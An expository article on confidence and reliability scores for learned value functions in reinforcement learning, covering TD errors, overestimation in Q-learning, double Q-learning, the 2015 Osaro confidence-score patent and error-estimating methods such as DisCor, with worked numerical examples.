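# Reliability estimates for learned value functions in reinforcement learning

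## What value functions predict, how they err and what a reliability score measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, then receives a numerical reward and observes the new state. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so most methods learn a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a state or an action, and let the agent take the action with the highest predicted value.

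These predictions are often wrong, and it is impossible to tell which ones from the values alone. A value of 10 might rest on a thousand trials, or a neural network might have extrapolated it to a state outside its data. A reliability score is a second learned number that estimates how accurate the value is. Researchers have used such scores to steer agents away from or towards actions whose values are doubtful, to decide which experience to learn from and to guide search. They have also used "confidence" to mean several different things, which causes many of the problems with these scores.

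### Returns, values and the TD error

One example from Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, is a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and a flat battery, after which someone has to rescue the robot, costs 3. What the robot should maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

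G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a can the robot collects on the tenth step counts for 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return when it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. A learned value function, also called a critic, can be a table for a small problem or a neural network for a large one.

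The usual way to train a critic is temporal-difference (TD) learning. After one step, from s to s′ with reward r, the learner computes the TD error δ and moves the old prediction a fraction α of the way:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a drive home from work, in which the "reward" is the minutes that pass and the value is the predicted number of minutes still to go. On leaving the highway, the driver predicts 15 minutes. Ten minutes later he is stuck behind a truck and predicts 10 more. Without discounting, the TD error is 10 + 10 − 15 = 5, and with α = ½ the prediction for the highway exit rises from 15 to 17.5. The driver can make this update before getting home. Learning "a guess from a guess", as the textbook puts it, is called bootstrapping, because the target for one estimate contains another estimate.

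The drive from the exit took 23 minutes, so the prediction was off by 8, but the TD error at that point was only 5. The other 3 minutes are in the next TD error, because the driver had predicted 10 more minutes but spent 10 behind the truck and then expected 3 more. If the values stay fixed during the trip, the discounted TD errors along the way add up to the full error, though any single one can be far from it.

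Even the 8 minutes can differ from the estimate's error, because V is supposed to predict the average drive and the truck may have been bad luck. If the average from that exit really is 15 minutes, the prediction was exactly right and the day was unusual. Any method that learns about errors from observed outcomes has to account for this chance variation.

### Where the errors come from

The simplest cause of error is too little data. An average of n independent returns with standard deviation σ is typically off by about σ/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many trials. With a constant step size α, even unlimited data does not eliminate the error, because the estimate keeps shifting with the latest outcomes. In a five-state random walk that Sutton and Barto simulate with α = 0.1, the estimates after 100 episodes are about as close to their true values as they ever get.

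Generalisation also causes errors. A network trained on some states must estimate values for all the others, and a good fit to the training data is only weak evidence that those estimates are accurate. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) demonstrated this without any randomness in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. They fitted polynomials to a known value curve for ten actions, giving each fit the exact true value at a set of whole-number states but leaving out two neighbouring states per action. A polynomial of degree 6 was not flexible enough to pass through all the points. One of degree 9 passed through every point but was less accurate between them. This result is relevant to neural networks because they are also very flexible.

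Training targets can also introduce error, because a value trained on r + γV(s′) inherits any error in V(s′), reduced only by the factor γ. Suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward, B's true value is 0, and the critic estimates it at 10. With γ = 0.9, the critic will settle on 9 for A. From then on, every visit to A yields a TD error of exactly zero, even though the value is wrong by 9 and there is plenty of data for A.

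### Why the maximum is too high

Suppose a state offers ten actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate carries independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The estimates average 0, but their maximum does not. The chance that all ten fall below x is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density, so the expected maximum is

∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

With two actions it would be 0.56, with a hundred about 2.5. Taking the best-looking option selects for lucky errors.

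Q-learning, a form of TD learning that Watkins introduced in 1989 and that underlies much of the field, takes a maximum over estimated values at every step. Its target is r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state. Errors in the estimates tend to inflate this maximum, which inflates the target for the preceding action. That action's inflated value can then enter the maximum used for the action before it, so the overestimation spreads backwards.

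The largest estimate can be too high even if the errors are not independent or random. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if m equally good actions have estimates whose errors sum to zero, with a mean squared error of C, the largest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and C = 1, the overestimate is at least 1/3. Typical overestimates are larger than this minimum.

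In practice, some action values are overestimated more than others, which can change the ranking of actions. If every value were too high by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the error would do no harm. Sutton and Barto give a small example in which going right ends the episode with zero reward, while going left leads to a state with many actions, each with a mean reward of −0.1 and a variance of 1. Going left is always a mistake, but Q-learning strongly favors it at first because some of the many noisy actions appear to have positive value. Van Hasselt and colleagues also found overestimation in DQN, the deep Q-network that had learned to play Atari video games from the screen. Its value estimates ended up consistently above the returns its policies actually earned, and in two games with extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began.

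*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) simulates a roulette table where the agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or leave with a reward of zero. After 100,000 rounds, each of which updated every action, Q-learning with a step size of 1/n valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A more slowly shrinking step size brought this down to about $9.60. The error persists because, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a step size of 1/n, an error shared by all the bets shrinks roughly as n to the power −0.05, so 100,000 updates remove less than half of it.

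Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two value tables and updates only one of them with each piece of experience. To compute a target for table A, the algorithm chooses the next action with the highest value in A, but uses table B's value for that action. B's errors come from different experience, so an action overestimated in A by chance does not get a matching overestimate in B. In the ten-action example, the expected result is 0, which is the correct value.

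Double estimation corrects this overestimation but can underestimate instead. Suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0, and their estimates have the same unit noise. The true maximum is 1, but the ordinary maximum averages 1.20. The double estimate averages 0.76, because the first table picks the worse action about 24 per cent of the time and the second table gives an unbiased estimate of whichever action was picked.

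Double DQN, the successor to DQN, uses a version of double Q-learning that needs less computation, in which the current network picks the action and an older copy of the same network evaluates it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, returned to training two value functions that bootstrap off each other. Their method overestimated less than Double DQN and scored better in aggregate over 57 Atari games. All these methods correct a bias on average, but they don't identify which of the agent's values are unreliable.

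### Four things that go by the name of confidence

To single out particular values, one needs a number attached to each. The literature offers at least four candidates:

- familiarity, or how often the agent has tried this action in this state (in large problems, some measure of how close the data comes to it);
- the expected size of the error, meaning the average distance between the learned Q(s,a) and the true expected return;
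- epistemic spread, the range of values that the data still leaves open, which researchers often measure as the disagreement within an ensemble, several critics trained on the same task;
- the variance of the return, or how widely actual outcomes scatter around their mean.

The last two match a standard distinction in statistics. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model's parameters due to a lack of data, and aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the process itself, which would remain even with infinite data. The distinction is slightly less clear in TD learning because a changing policy also makes the targets vary. Özalp counts that variation as aleatoric.

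A lottery that the agent has played many times shows how the candidate measures of reliability differ. A ticket costs $1 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying $500, so its expected value is −$0.50 and the standard deviation of a single result is about $15.80. An agent that has averaged the results of a million tickets knows the expected value with a standard error of about 1.6 cents. Familiarity is high and both the error and the epistemic spread are tiny, but the variance of the return is very large. An agent that treated this variance as uncertainty about its estimate would distrust a well-supported number. It might still have reason to avoid the lottery if large swings are bad in themselves, but that reason is a preference about outcomes and doesn't bear on the estimate's accuracy. The reverse can also happen. If a lever always pays $3 but the agent has never pulled it, the return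 has no variance even though the agent knows nothing about the lever's value.

Roulette is a worse case because the measures that should reveal errors fail together. Even after 100,000 updates per bet, every value was wrong by more than $22. An ensemble would probably not have helped much, since other Q-learners trained on the same game would develop the same upward bias and agree on values that were wrong.

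Users of a value function want to know its expected error, but they can't measure it directly because the true value is unknown. The other three quantities are stand-ins for it, and recent work has begun to test how well they serve that purpose. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) took data from a partly trained policy on a simulated pole-balancing task. They sorted a fixed set of states into familiar and unfamiliar ones by how often the policy visited their neighbourhood. They then checked separately whether the uncertainty estimate was higher on the unfamiliar states and whether it correlated with the actual error in value.

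Their experiments also show how an ensemble's spread can be misleading. On a simple curve-fitting problem, the ten networks in an ensemble stopped disagreeing in the gaps between clusters of data, where they should have disagreed most. One remedy is to add a fixed random function to each network. Training cancels this function wherever there is data, and what remains elsewhere serves as the uncertainty. Under TD learning, however, the random functions enter the targets and act like noise in the reward. Diaz-Bone and colleagues got better results on both checks by using separate networks to learn the reward and the leftover randomness. Calibration concerns whether the size of such a score matches the errors that actually occur.

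### Two ways to adjust a value, and three places to do it

Given a score, there are two basic ways to apply it. One multiplies the value by a confidence c between 0 and 1, which is the approach of the 2015 patent of the company Osaro:

adjusted value = c(s,a) · Q(s,a)

The other subtracts a penalty proportional to an uncertainty u, with a constant κ that sets its strength:

adjusted value = Q(s,a) − κu(s,a)

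Multiplying a value by c and subtracting κu from it can look interchangeable. Suppose one action has a value of 10 with c = 0.5 and u = 5, and another has a value of 6 with c = 0.9 and u = 0.5. Multiplication gives 5 and 5.4, and subtraction with κ = 1 gives 5 and 5.5. Both methods favour the second action, whose value is more certain.

If the reward at every step of an endless task falls by 2, then with γ = 0.9 all values fall by 20, to −10 and −14, and the same action is still better. The subtractive rule still ranks the second action higher, at −14.5 against −15. The multiplicative rule gives −5 and −12.6, so it now ranks the less reliable first action higher, because shrinking a negative number towards zero raises it. Its ranking therefore depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies. The subtractive rule avoids this problem, but it requires u in the same units as the reward and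 a chosen value of κ.

A negative κ turns the penalty into a bonus, and researchers disagree about which sign is right. Pessimism lowers the value of an uncertain action to guard against the inflated maximum, while optimism raises it to encourage the agent to try the action. Özalp subtracts a multiple of the aleatoric standard deviation inside the TD target, and argues that epistemic uncertainty should not contribute to pessimism at all, because it marks the states and actions an agent should visit. Özalp offers this as an opinion, and it is reasonable for an agent that can explore safely, but much less convincing where a trial is dangerous or impossible. Diaz-Bone and colleagues avoid a single choice by training two policies. One collects experience and maximises value plus a multiple of the uncertainty, while the other maximises the plain estimate.

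A score can be used when the agent chooses an action, as in the example above. It can also be used during training, to decide how much each update counts or which stored experience to replay. Training methods often replay transitions with large TD errors more frequently. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) shows through analysis and experiments that this can replay noisy transitions too often, because TD errors can reflect aleatoric noise. In the lottery, even with a perfect value of −$0.50, each losing ticket produces a TD error of −0.50 and each winning one an error of 499.50, and replay cannot reduce either. The remaining use is in search, where a program looks ahead through possible sequences of actions and a score can help determine which branch to extend and when to stop.

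### Early confidence intervals

The first measures of this kind were used to choose actions optimistically. *Interval-based Techniques* (1996) describes Kaelbling's interval estimation algorithm for the simplest case, in which each action either succeeds or fails. The agent counts trials and successes for each action, computes a confidence interval for the success rate, and picks the action whose interval has the highest upper end. Suppose one action has succeeded 60 times out of 100 and another twice out of 4. With the normal approximation (rough for only four trials), the upper ends of the 95 per cent intervals are about 0.70 and 0.99, so the agent tries the second action. If that action keeps failing, its interval narrows, the upper end falls, and the agent switches to the first. A pessimistic agent with the same counts would compare the lower ends, 0.50 and 0.01, and choose the first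 action from the start.

*Interval Estimation for Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms in Continuous-State Domains* (White and White, 2010) extended the idea to learned value functions in problems with continuous states. It uses the statistical bootstrap, which is unrelated to bootstrapping in TD learning. The algorithm stores the critic's most recent parameter settings and computes Q(s,a) under each. It then draws random blocks of consecutive values from this series and averages them, repeating this many times. It draws blocks because successive values depend on one another. The spread of the averages gives the interval.

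In White and White's main test, an agent could go to a small goal that always paid 1 or to a "flashing" goal that paid 100, −100, 5, −5 or 50 with equal probability, for an average of 10 and a standard deviation of about 66. Over 200 episodes, averaged across 30 runs, only the agent with bootstrapped intervals converged on the flashing goal. Agents using standard exploration methods mostly drifted towards the small one. An agent that subtracted even one standard deviation of the payoff would have rated the flashing goal at −56 and avoided it. White and White also used the intervals to tune a learning parameter and to detect change. When a better goal appeared elsewhere after 150 episodes, the agent found it in 70 per cent of runs.

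White and White also noticed that when the critic uses many separate features, some parameters may never have been updated. The stored values of each such parameter are all identical, so the interval shrinks to zero width where the agent has the least experience. They worked around this by treating each parameter separately and using only the occasions on which it changed, but they had no proof that this gives valid intervals.

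White and White's guarantee also covers only the average of the critic's own recent estimates. The interval therefore measures how much the estimate has been moving, not how far it is from the true return. If the estimated value of a roulette bet had stayed near $22.65 for thousands of updates, its interval would be very narrow.

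## A confidence function that scales action values: the Osaro patent of 2015

The plainest statement of the multiplicative approach is US patent 9,536,191, *Reinforcement Learning Using Confidence Scores*. Its inventors, Arel, Kahane and Rohanimanesh, filed it in November 2015 for Osaro, a San Francisco company, and the patent office granted it in January 2017. Its example agents include a simulated video-game player and an industrial robot that grasps objects.

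The agent in the patent learns an ordinary critic, Q(s,a), and a confidence function, which takes the same state and action and returns a score c(s,a). The patent defines this score as a measure of confidence that Q(s,a) is an accurate estimate of the return. Either function can be a table or a neural network.

The agent uses the score to mark down poorly supported values when it chooses an action, and to shrink updates that depend on such values when it learns. A system can do either without the other.

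### The adjusted value

At each step the agent looks up the value and the score of every available action and computes

p(s,a) = (Q(s,a) − Qmin) × c(s,a)

Here c lies between 0 and 1, and Qmin is a constant the designer sets in advance to the lowest value any action could have.

Subtracting Qmin first fixes the flaw in the plain product cQ, which rewards low confidence when values are negative. In the earlier example, lowering every reward by 2 reversed the ranking of two actions. That change lowers Qmin by the same 20 as the action values, from 0 to −20, so the adjusted values stay at 5 and 5.4. The fix works only while every estimate stays above Qmin. A neural network can output a lower value, which makes Q − Qmin negative, and lower confidence then raises the adjusted value again.

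Adding Qmin to the adjusted value shows what the rule amounts to:

p + Qmin = cQ + (1 − c)Qmin

Qmin is the same for every action, so adding it does not change which action ranks highest. An agent that picks the highest p therefore chooses as if each action had probability c of being worth its estimated value and probability 1 − c of being worth the lowest possible value.

Scaling an action's value by its confidence score penalizes uncertainty harshly. A value of 10 might be uncertain because the true value lies somewhere between 8 and 12, or because the action might wreck the robot. A single score of 0.6 cannot distinguish these cases, and the formula treats both as if the action might wreck the robot.

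The same expression can also be written as a penalty:

p + Qmin = Q − (1 − c)(Q − Qmin)

The penalty grows as the value rises above the minimum. With c = 0.6 and Qmin = 0, a value of 10 drops by 4 and a value of 100 drops by 40. This has some appeal because the highest estimates are the most likely to be inflated, but an accurate value drops by as much as an inflated one of the same size.

### How much depends on the worst case

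Suppose action A has a value of 10 and a score of 0.6, and action B has a value of 4 and a score of 0.9. Which one the agent prefers depends on Qmin:

| Qmin | Adjusted value of A | Adjusted value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3.6 | A |
| −8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | tie |
| −20 | 18 | 21.6 | B |
| −1,000 | 606 | 903.6 | B |

The agent's choice changes at Qmin = −8, where 0.6(10 − Qmin) = 0.9(4 − Qmin). As Qmin falls further, the difference between the two values matters less, until the agent picks the action with the highest confidence score. A designer who sets Qmin very low as a precaution therefore gets an agent that ignores most of what its critic has learned.

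Arel and colleagues do not explain how to find Qmin. One simple lower bound is r_min/(1 − γ), the return from receiving the worst reward at every step forever. If the worst reward is −1, the bound is −10 for γ = 0.9 and −100 for γ = 0.99. Raising the discount factor can therefore make the agent much more cautious, even in a task where rewards come within a few steps and the action values hardly change.

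Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot shows that even a careful designer could reasonably choose different values of Qmin, and that the choice can change the robot's behaviour. The robot receives a reward of −3 when its battery runs flat, so with γ = 0.9 the simple lower bound on its return is −30. But the people who rescue the robot also recharge it, so it can run flat at most every second step, and its worst possible return is about −15.8. Suppose the robot values searching at 10 with a score of 0.7, and waiting at 5 with a score of 0.85. Each value is scaled by subtracting Qmin and multiplying by the score. With Qmin = −15.8, searching gets 18.1 and waiting 17.7, so the robot searches. With Qmin = −30, searching gets 28 and waiting 29.75, so it waits.

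### Choosing among adjusted values

The patent covers three ways to choose an action. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest adjusted value. An epsilon-greedy agent usually does the same, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. A third kind of agent adds random noise to each adjusted value and then takes the action with the highest result. The noise for each action is drawn separately from a normal distribution with standard deviation βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the adjusted values across all actions. Arel and colleagues suggest a β between 0.05 and 0.2.

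With two actions, noise of this size has practically no effect. The gap between two values is always 2σ, where σ is their standard deviation, while the difference between two noise terms has a standard deviation of √2βσ. Even at β = 0.2, the noise would have to favour the lower-valued action by about seven standard deviations to change the choice, which happens less than once in a billion choices. This holds for any pair of values because the noise scales with the gap. With more actions, the noise can change the choice between nearly equal values, but it will rarely raise a much lower value to the top.

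Most of the exploration therefore has to come from ε. Without it, the rule tends to favor actions that have already been tried, because trying an action raises its score and hence its adjusted value. Other actions may never be tried.

### How the score rises

After the agent takes action a in state s, reaches state s′ and selects its next action a′, it updates the score of the earlier pair. In the version for tables, the rule is

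c(s,a) ← min[1, c(s,a) + μc(s′,a′)]

where μ is a small constant, for instance between 0.001 and 0.02. Every visit raises the score, and it rises faster when the score of the next pair is high. Since Q(s,a) bootstraps from Q(s′,a′), experience of (s,a) is worth more once Q(s′,a′) is itself well supported.

In an example task, the episode ends after three steps in a row, every score starts at 0.1, and μ is 0.01. Arel and colleagues give no rule for the last step, which has no next action, but a next score of 1 is natural because nothing remains to predict. After 90 episodes, the agent has made each step 90 times, and the scores are 1 for the last step, 0.59 for the middle one and 0.35 for the first. Confidence spreads backwards from the end of the task, just as accurate values do.

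Under this rule, no score can rise if every score starts at 0. If an agent keeps going round a loop of states in which every score starts at 0.1, the scores raise one another by about 1 per cent a lap and all reach 1 after roughly 230 laps, whether or not the values in the loop have settled.

As an alternative, Arel and colleagues suggest computing the score from how often the agent has visited a state or tried an action there. There is some evidence that this simpler option is worse. Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein (2018), in *DORA The Explorer*, studied a score that spreads backwards in a similar way. They called it an E-value, started it at 1 for every pair, and updated it like the value of a task without any rewards:

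E(s,a) ← (1 − α)E(s,a) + αγ_E E(s′,a′)

The true value of such a task is 0, so whatever remains of the initial value of 1 indicates missing experience. With γ_E = 0, the E-value after n visits is (1 − α)ⁿ, which is equivalent to a visit count. With a larger γ_E, the E-value falls more slowly when the action leads to unfamiliar states.

Choshen and colleagues used a small simulated bridge, where they could calculate the correct values, to record the error in each Q-value after every episode and compare it with the visit count and the count implied by the E-value. The errors shrank as visits increased, but state-action pairs with the same number of visits could have very different errors. When plotted against the E-value count, the errors of all pairs lay on nearly the same curve. This supports the idea of passing familiarity backwards, at least in a tiny problem where the agent's main difficulty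 is lack of experience.

Unlike the patent's score, the E-value can also get worse. Suppose a pair's E-value has fallen to 0.1 and the action then leads to an entirely new state, with an E-value of 1. With α = 0.1 and γ_E = 0.9, the pair's E-value rises to 0.18, which suggests that the agent has more to learn about this action than it seemed. Under the patent's rule, the same discovery would still raise the confidence score, but by less than usual.

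### Scaling the TD error

The score also affects how fast the critic learns. The agent computes the TD error from the action it actually takes next, and multiplies it by the confidence in that next value:

δ = r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

ΔQ(s,a) = α · δ · c(s′,a′)

The aim is to stop errors from unfamiliar states spreading to familiar ones. In the earlier example, state A inherits its error from state B because the critic values B at 10 instead of 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, ten ordinary updates take A's value from 0 to 9.0. If B has a confidence score of 0.1, the same ten updates take it only to 3.6. If the agent has learned B's true value by then, it has much less error to correct at A. If B's value never improves, A's value still converges to 9, because the scaling slows the updates without changing the value they converge to.

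When an action can lead to several states, however, scaling can change the answer. Imagine an action that earns 1 on 99 per cent of tries and costs 200 on the rest, and ignore everything that happens afterwards. Its true value is −1.01, so the agent should avoid it. The ordinary outcome leads to a familiar state with a score of 1. The disaster is rare, so the state that follows it is unfamiliar and has a score of, say, 0.1. The critic then settles around the confidence-weighted average:

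(0.99 × 1 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.1 × (−200)) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ +0.80

The action now looks worthwhile. A method meant to make the agent careful can therefore make it underestimate a rare, large loss. The loss of 200 was observed, not estimated, but the formula multiplies the whole TD error by the score, so it scales down reliable rewards along with unreliable predictions. The distortion shrinks as the rare state's score rises, but with μ = 0.01 that takes at least 90 visits to the state, or about 9,000 tries of the action.

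Lee, Laskin and colleagues (2020), in *SUNRISE*, tested a milder relative of this update. They trained an ensemble of five agents using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, and weighted each update by

w = sigmoid(−T × standard deviation of the five values for the next state and action) + 0.5

where the sigmoid function squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1 and T sets how quickly the weight falls. When the critics agree perfectly the weight is 1, and however much they disagree it never falls below 0.5. Lee and colleagues chose this floor because they found it stable in practice. It also limits the damage in the example above. With a weight of 0.5 for the disaster, the action's value comes out at about −0.01, which is still too high but no longer attractive.

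Lee and colleagues' method beat ordinary SAC on each of five simulated robot tasks, averaged over ten runs of 200,000 steps. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, because the method also uses an ensemble and a different way to explore. Lee and colleagues do report that the weighted updates helped in tasks with noisy rewards, where they would expect the largest benefit.

Researchers still use updates of this kind. *HypEMBER* (2026), on the control of dynamical systems, includes SUNRISE's weighted critic. *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to training language models, where another model's judgement supplies the reward. It weights each sample by the product of ratings for the question's quality and the judges' confidence, with a floor of 0.1 so that doubtful samples still count a little. The patent has no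 such floor, so if every score starts at 0, every update is also 0 and the agent learns nothing.

### Starting from a mentor's data

Low initial scores make early learning slow, so Arel and colleagues propose initializing the value and confidence functions with data from a "mentor", which can be a person or another agent. The data include the return that followed each of the mentor's actions. For every state-action pair in the data, the designer sets the value in the table to the mentor's return and the confidence to a fixed high number. All other pairs get a lower confidence. If the two functions are neural networks instead of tables, the designer trains them with the same numbers as labels.

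The agent then begins with a strong preference for what the mentor did. Suppose the mentor's action returned 3 and has a confidence of 0.9, while an action the mentor never took has a confidence of 0.1. With Qmin = 0, the other action needs an estimated value above 27 for the agent to choose it. This preference is sensible if the mentor is good and mistakes are serious, but it makes improvement difficult if the mentor is mediocre.

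The high confidence is also not always justified. A single return is only one sample. If a mentor happened to win $500 with a $1 lottery ticket, the agent would value buying a ticket at $499 with high confidence. The return also depends on what the mentor did afterward. A skilled driver may do well after taking a narrow mountain road, but the same choice can be much worse for a beginner.

Wang and Taylor (2018), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reuse of Prior Knowledge*, let the agent adjust how much it relies on a demonstrator. They trained a network to imitate the demonstrator's choices and kept two scores for each state, one for following this network and one for following the agent's own Q-values. After each step, the agent moved the score of the source it had used towards the reward it received plus the discounted score of the next state. Wang and Taylor call these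 scores confidence, but each one estimates the return from following a source, so the network's score falls if the demonstrator's advice turns out badly.

Their tests included balancing a pole on a cart. Without demonstrations, the learner reached an average score of 951. With demonstrations from an agent that moved at random, it averaged 942 and ended up following them on only 2 per cent of steps. With demonstrations from a competent agent, it averaged 2,411 and still followed them on 32 per cent of steps. In a similar test in a Mario video game, the learner followed the random demonstrations on 1 per cent of steps and the best ones on 28 per cent.

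Wang and Taylor compared this with the older method CHAT, which computes confidence from the demonstrations alone and does not revise it during learning. CHAT did well on the pole task when given only the competent agent's demonstrations, scoring 1,766. When they mixed five sets of demonstrations, from random to competent, CHAT fell to 983, barely better than no demonstrations, while the method with revisable scores reached 2,286. The patent's agent might do better than CHAT on mixed demonstrations, since it also stores the mentor's returns and a bad demonstration usually has a bad return. But it has no way to withdraw its confidence from a mentor whose returns it cannot reproduce.

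Scores that change with results can also show where an agent needs help. In the Mario game, Wang and Taylor's agent asked a person for more demonstrations only where its score for the existing ones was below average. This cut the person's demonstration time by 44 per cent, and the agent's final score was slightly higher than with the full set of demonstrations (1,736 against 1,684).

### Familiarity or accuracy

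The patent defines confidence in terms of accuracy, but the update of c includes neither the TD error nor any observed return. The score would therefore rise just as much if the agent made the same large mistake on every visit as it would if every prediction were perfect. In the roulette example, every score would have reached 1 while the values were still badly inflated.

A changed environment causes the same problem. If the goal moves after the confidence scores have reached 1, the agent gets large TD errors at each step, but the scores stay at 1. Because high scores mean full-sized updates, the critic can relearn the familiar route as quickly as an ordinary critic would. Until it has done so, however, the adjusted values are not discounted for being out of date. Later methods train the score on the critic's measured errors instead.

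Another difficulty is that the formula for p treats the score c as a probability, although its size depends heavily on μ, which the designer picks. The method includes no check on which value of μ gives the more accurate score. Take a pair that starts at 0.1 and always leads to a pair with a score of 1. After 45 visits, its own score is 1 if μ is 0.02 and only 0.145 if μ is 0.001. Both settings are within the suggested range and the evidence is identical, but the agent accepts the value in full with the first setting and gives the worst case a weight of 85 per cent with the second.

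With a neural network, the confidence score may not even track familiarity. Arel and colleagues set the network's training error at each step to μc(s′,a′), which pushes the output up. Because a network shares its parameters across all states, raising the score for one state-action pair can raise it for others, whereas a table changes only the entry for the visited pair. After the initial mentor data, if there is any, no training example pushes the score down, so the network could end up outputting high confidence everywhere, including for states the agent has never visited.

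Among other advantages, the inventors claim that using confidence to select actions can increase the range of states the agent visits, and that it avoids prolonged learning by making the system favour high-confidence actions. These effects conflict. The rule for p clearly produces the preference for high-confidence actions, but it gives no reason to expect wider exploration. Wider exploration has to come from random choices, and the preference for familiar actions works against it whenever the agent isn't choosing at random.

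An agent can discount unreliable estimates and still explore widely, but uncertainty must reduce an estimate's weight in learning and increase an action's score in exploration. Lee and colleagues' agent learns less from a transition when its critics disagree about the next value. When exploring, it picks the action with the highest sum of average value and a multiple of the disagreement. Choshen and colleagues also used their score as a bonus for unfamiliar actions. In the Atari game Freeway, known to require a lot of exploration, their agent converged in about 2 million steps, compared with about 10 million for an earlier method based on estimated visit counts.

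Arel and colleagues report no experiment. The patent contains no test scores, learning curves or comparison with an agent that lacks a confidence function, so it provides no data to support the claim that the method reduces the experience an agent needs. The results for SUNRISE and DORA cannot serve as evidence for the patent's method of action selection, because both explore by raising the value of uncertain actions, whereas the patent's formula lowers it.

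## Training a second network on the critic's errors: DisCor, ReaPER and DEUP

The patent's confidence score rises with every visit to a state, even if the predictions there are poor. An obvious improvement is to train a second network on the critic's actual errors, so that a state with poor predictions gets a low score even if it has been visited often. Labels for this network are hard to obtain because the true expected return is unknown.

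The return that followed an action is a noisy substitute for the action's true value, and it depends on the policy the agent was following at the time. The TD error is available after every step, but it doesn't measure the part of a value's error that comes from its target. In the earlier example, state A had a TD error of zero while its value was wrong by 9. DisCor, ReaPER and DEUP, three methods published between 2020 and 2025, all build their scores from TD errors when applied to reinforcement learning. They differ mainly in how they handle bad targets.

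### Why visiting a state may not correct it

In a task that lasts a single step, such as choosing a slot machine, an agent that overestimates a machine will play it, get lower payouts than expected and lower its estimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback and argues that it can fail in longer tasks. The target for a state the agent visits often may depend on value estimates for later states it rarely visits, and further visits to the earlier state don't correct those estimates.

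Their example is a tree of seven states with two actions in each. Every episode starts at the root and ends at a leaf, where the agent receives its only reward. The agent reaches each leaf only occasionally, so errors there last longest, and they feed into all the values above. The critic also shares parameters between states, so a wrong update near the root can make a correct leaf value wrong.

Kumar and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a grid world where they could calculate the true values. For long stretches of training, the error tended to grow in the states the agent visited most. Missing data cannot explain this, because the learner had access to every possible transition. The result is a problem for any score that, like the patent's, treats a visit as evidence of accuracy.

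The DisCor paper also proves that, on a family of deeper trees, the number of updates Q-learning needs when it learns from the agent's own experience can grow exponentially with the depth H, as γ^(−H). For γ = 0.99 and 100 levels, that factor is only about 2.7, so the theorem shows that the problem exists but not that it is severe.

### The error recursion

DisCor (short for distribution correction) estimates the critic's error with a second network, which learns in much the same way as the critic. Let Qₖ be the critic after k rounds of training, Q* the true value under the best policy, and y the average target for the latest round:

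y(s,a) = E[r + γ max Qₖ₋₁(s′,a′)]

Adding and subtracting y splits the error into two parts, and the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes:

|Qₖ − Q*| ≤ |Qₖ − y| + |y − Q*|

The term |Qₖ − y| is the local mismatch between the value and its target. For the other term, note that Q* equals its own target, E[r + γ max Q*(s′,a′)]. The rewards cancel, which leaves γ times the difference between the two maxima. If Qₖ₋₁ and Q* favour the same action a′ in the next state, this difference is just the critic's previous error for that action. DisCor therefore trains its error estimate Δ to satisfy

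Δₖ(s,a) = |Qₖ(s,a) − y(s,a)| + γE[Δₖ₋₁(s′,a′)]

where a′ is the action the critic currently rates highest in s′. This has the form of an ordinary value function with the mismatch in place of the reward, so the usual TD methods can train it. (Methods that learn the variance of a value use recursions of the same shape.)

The derivation assumes that the critic and Q* give the same action the highest value. For cases where they may not, Kumar and colleagues add to the bound an offset that grows with the distance between the agent's policy and the best one. If a greedy agent chooses wrongly in even one state, the offset is at least 2R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward. No value can be wrong by more than that, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has nearly solved the task. Because the offset is the same for every state and action, DisCor leaves it out and relies on the differences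 in Δ. The theorem does not guarantee that a larger Δ means a larger error, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

### A three-state chain

Suppose A leads to B, B leads to C, and leaving C ends the episode with a reward of 10. There are no other rewards, and γ = 0.9. The critic believes that C is worth 20 and has adjusted A and B to match. If Δ starts at 0 and the critic stays fixed for the moment, three rounds of the recursion give:

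| State | True value | Estimate | TD error | Δ, round 1 | Δ, round 2 | Δ, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 16.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| B | 9 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 20 | −10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The TD errors reveal a problem only at C. After three rounds, Δ equals the true error in every state.

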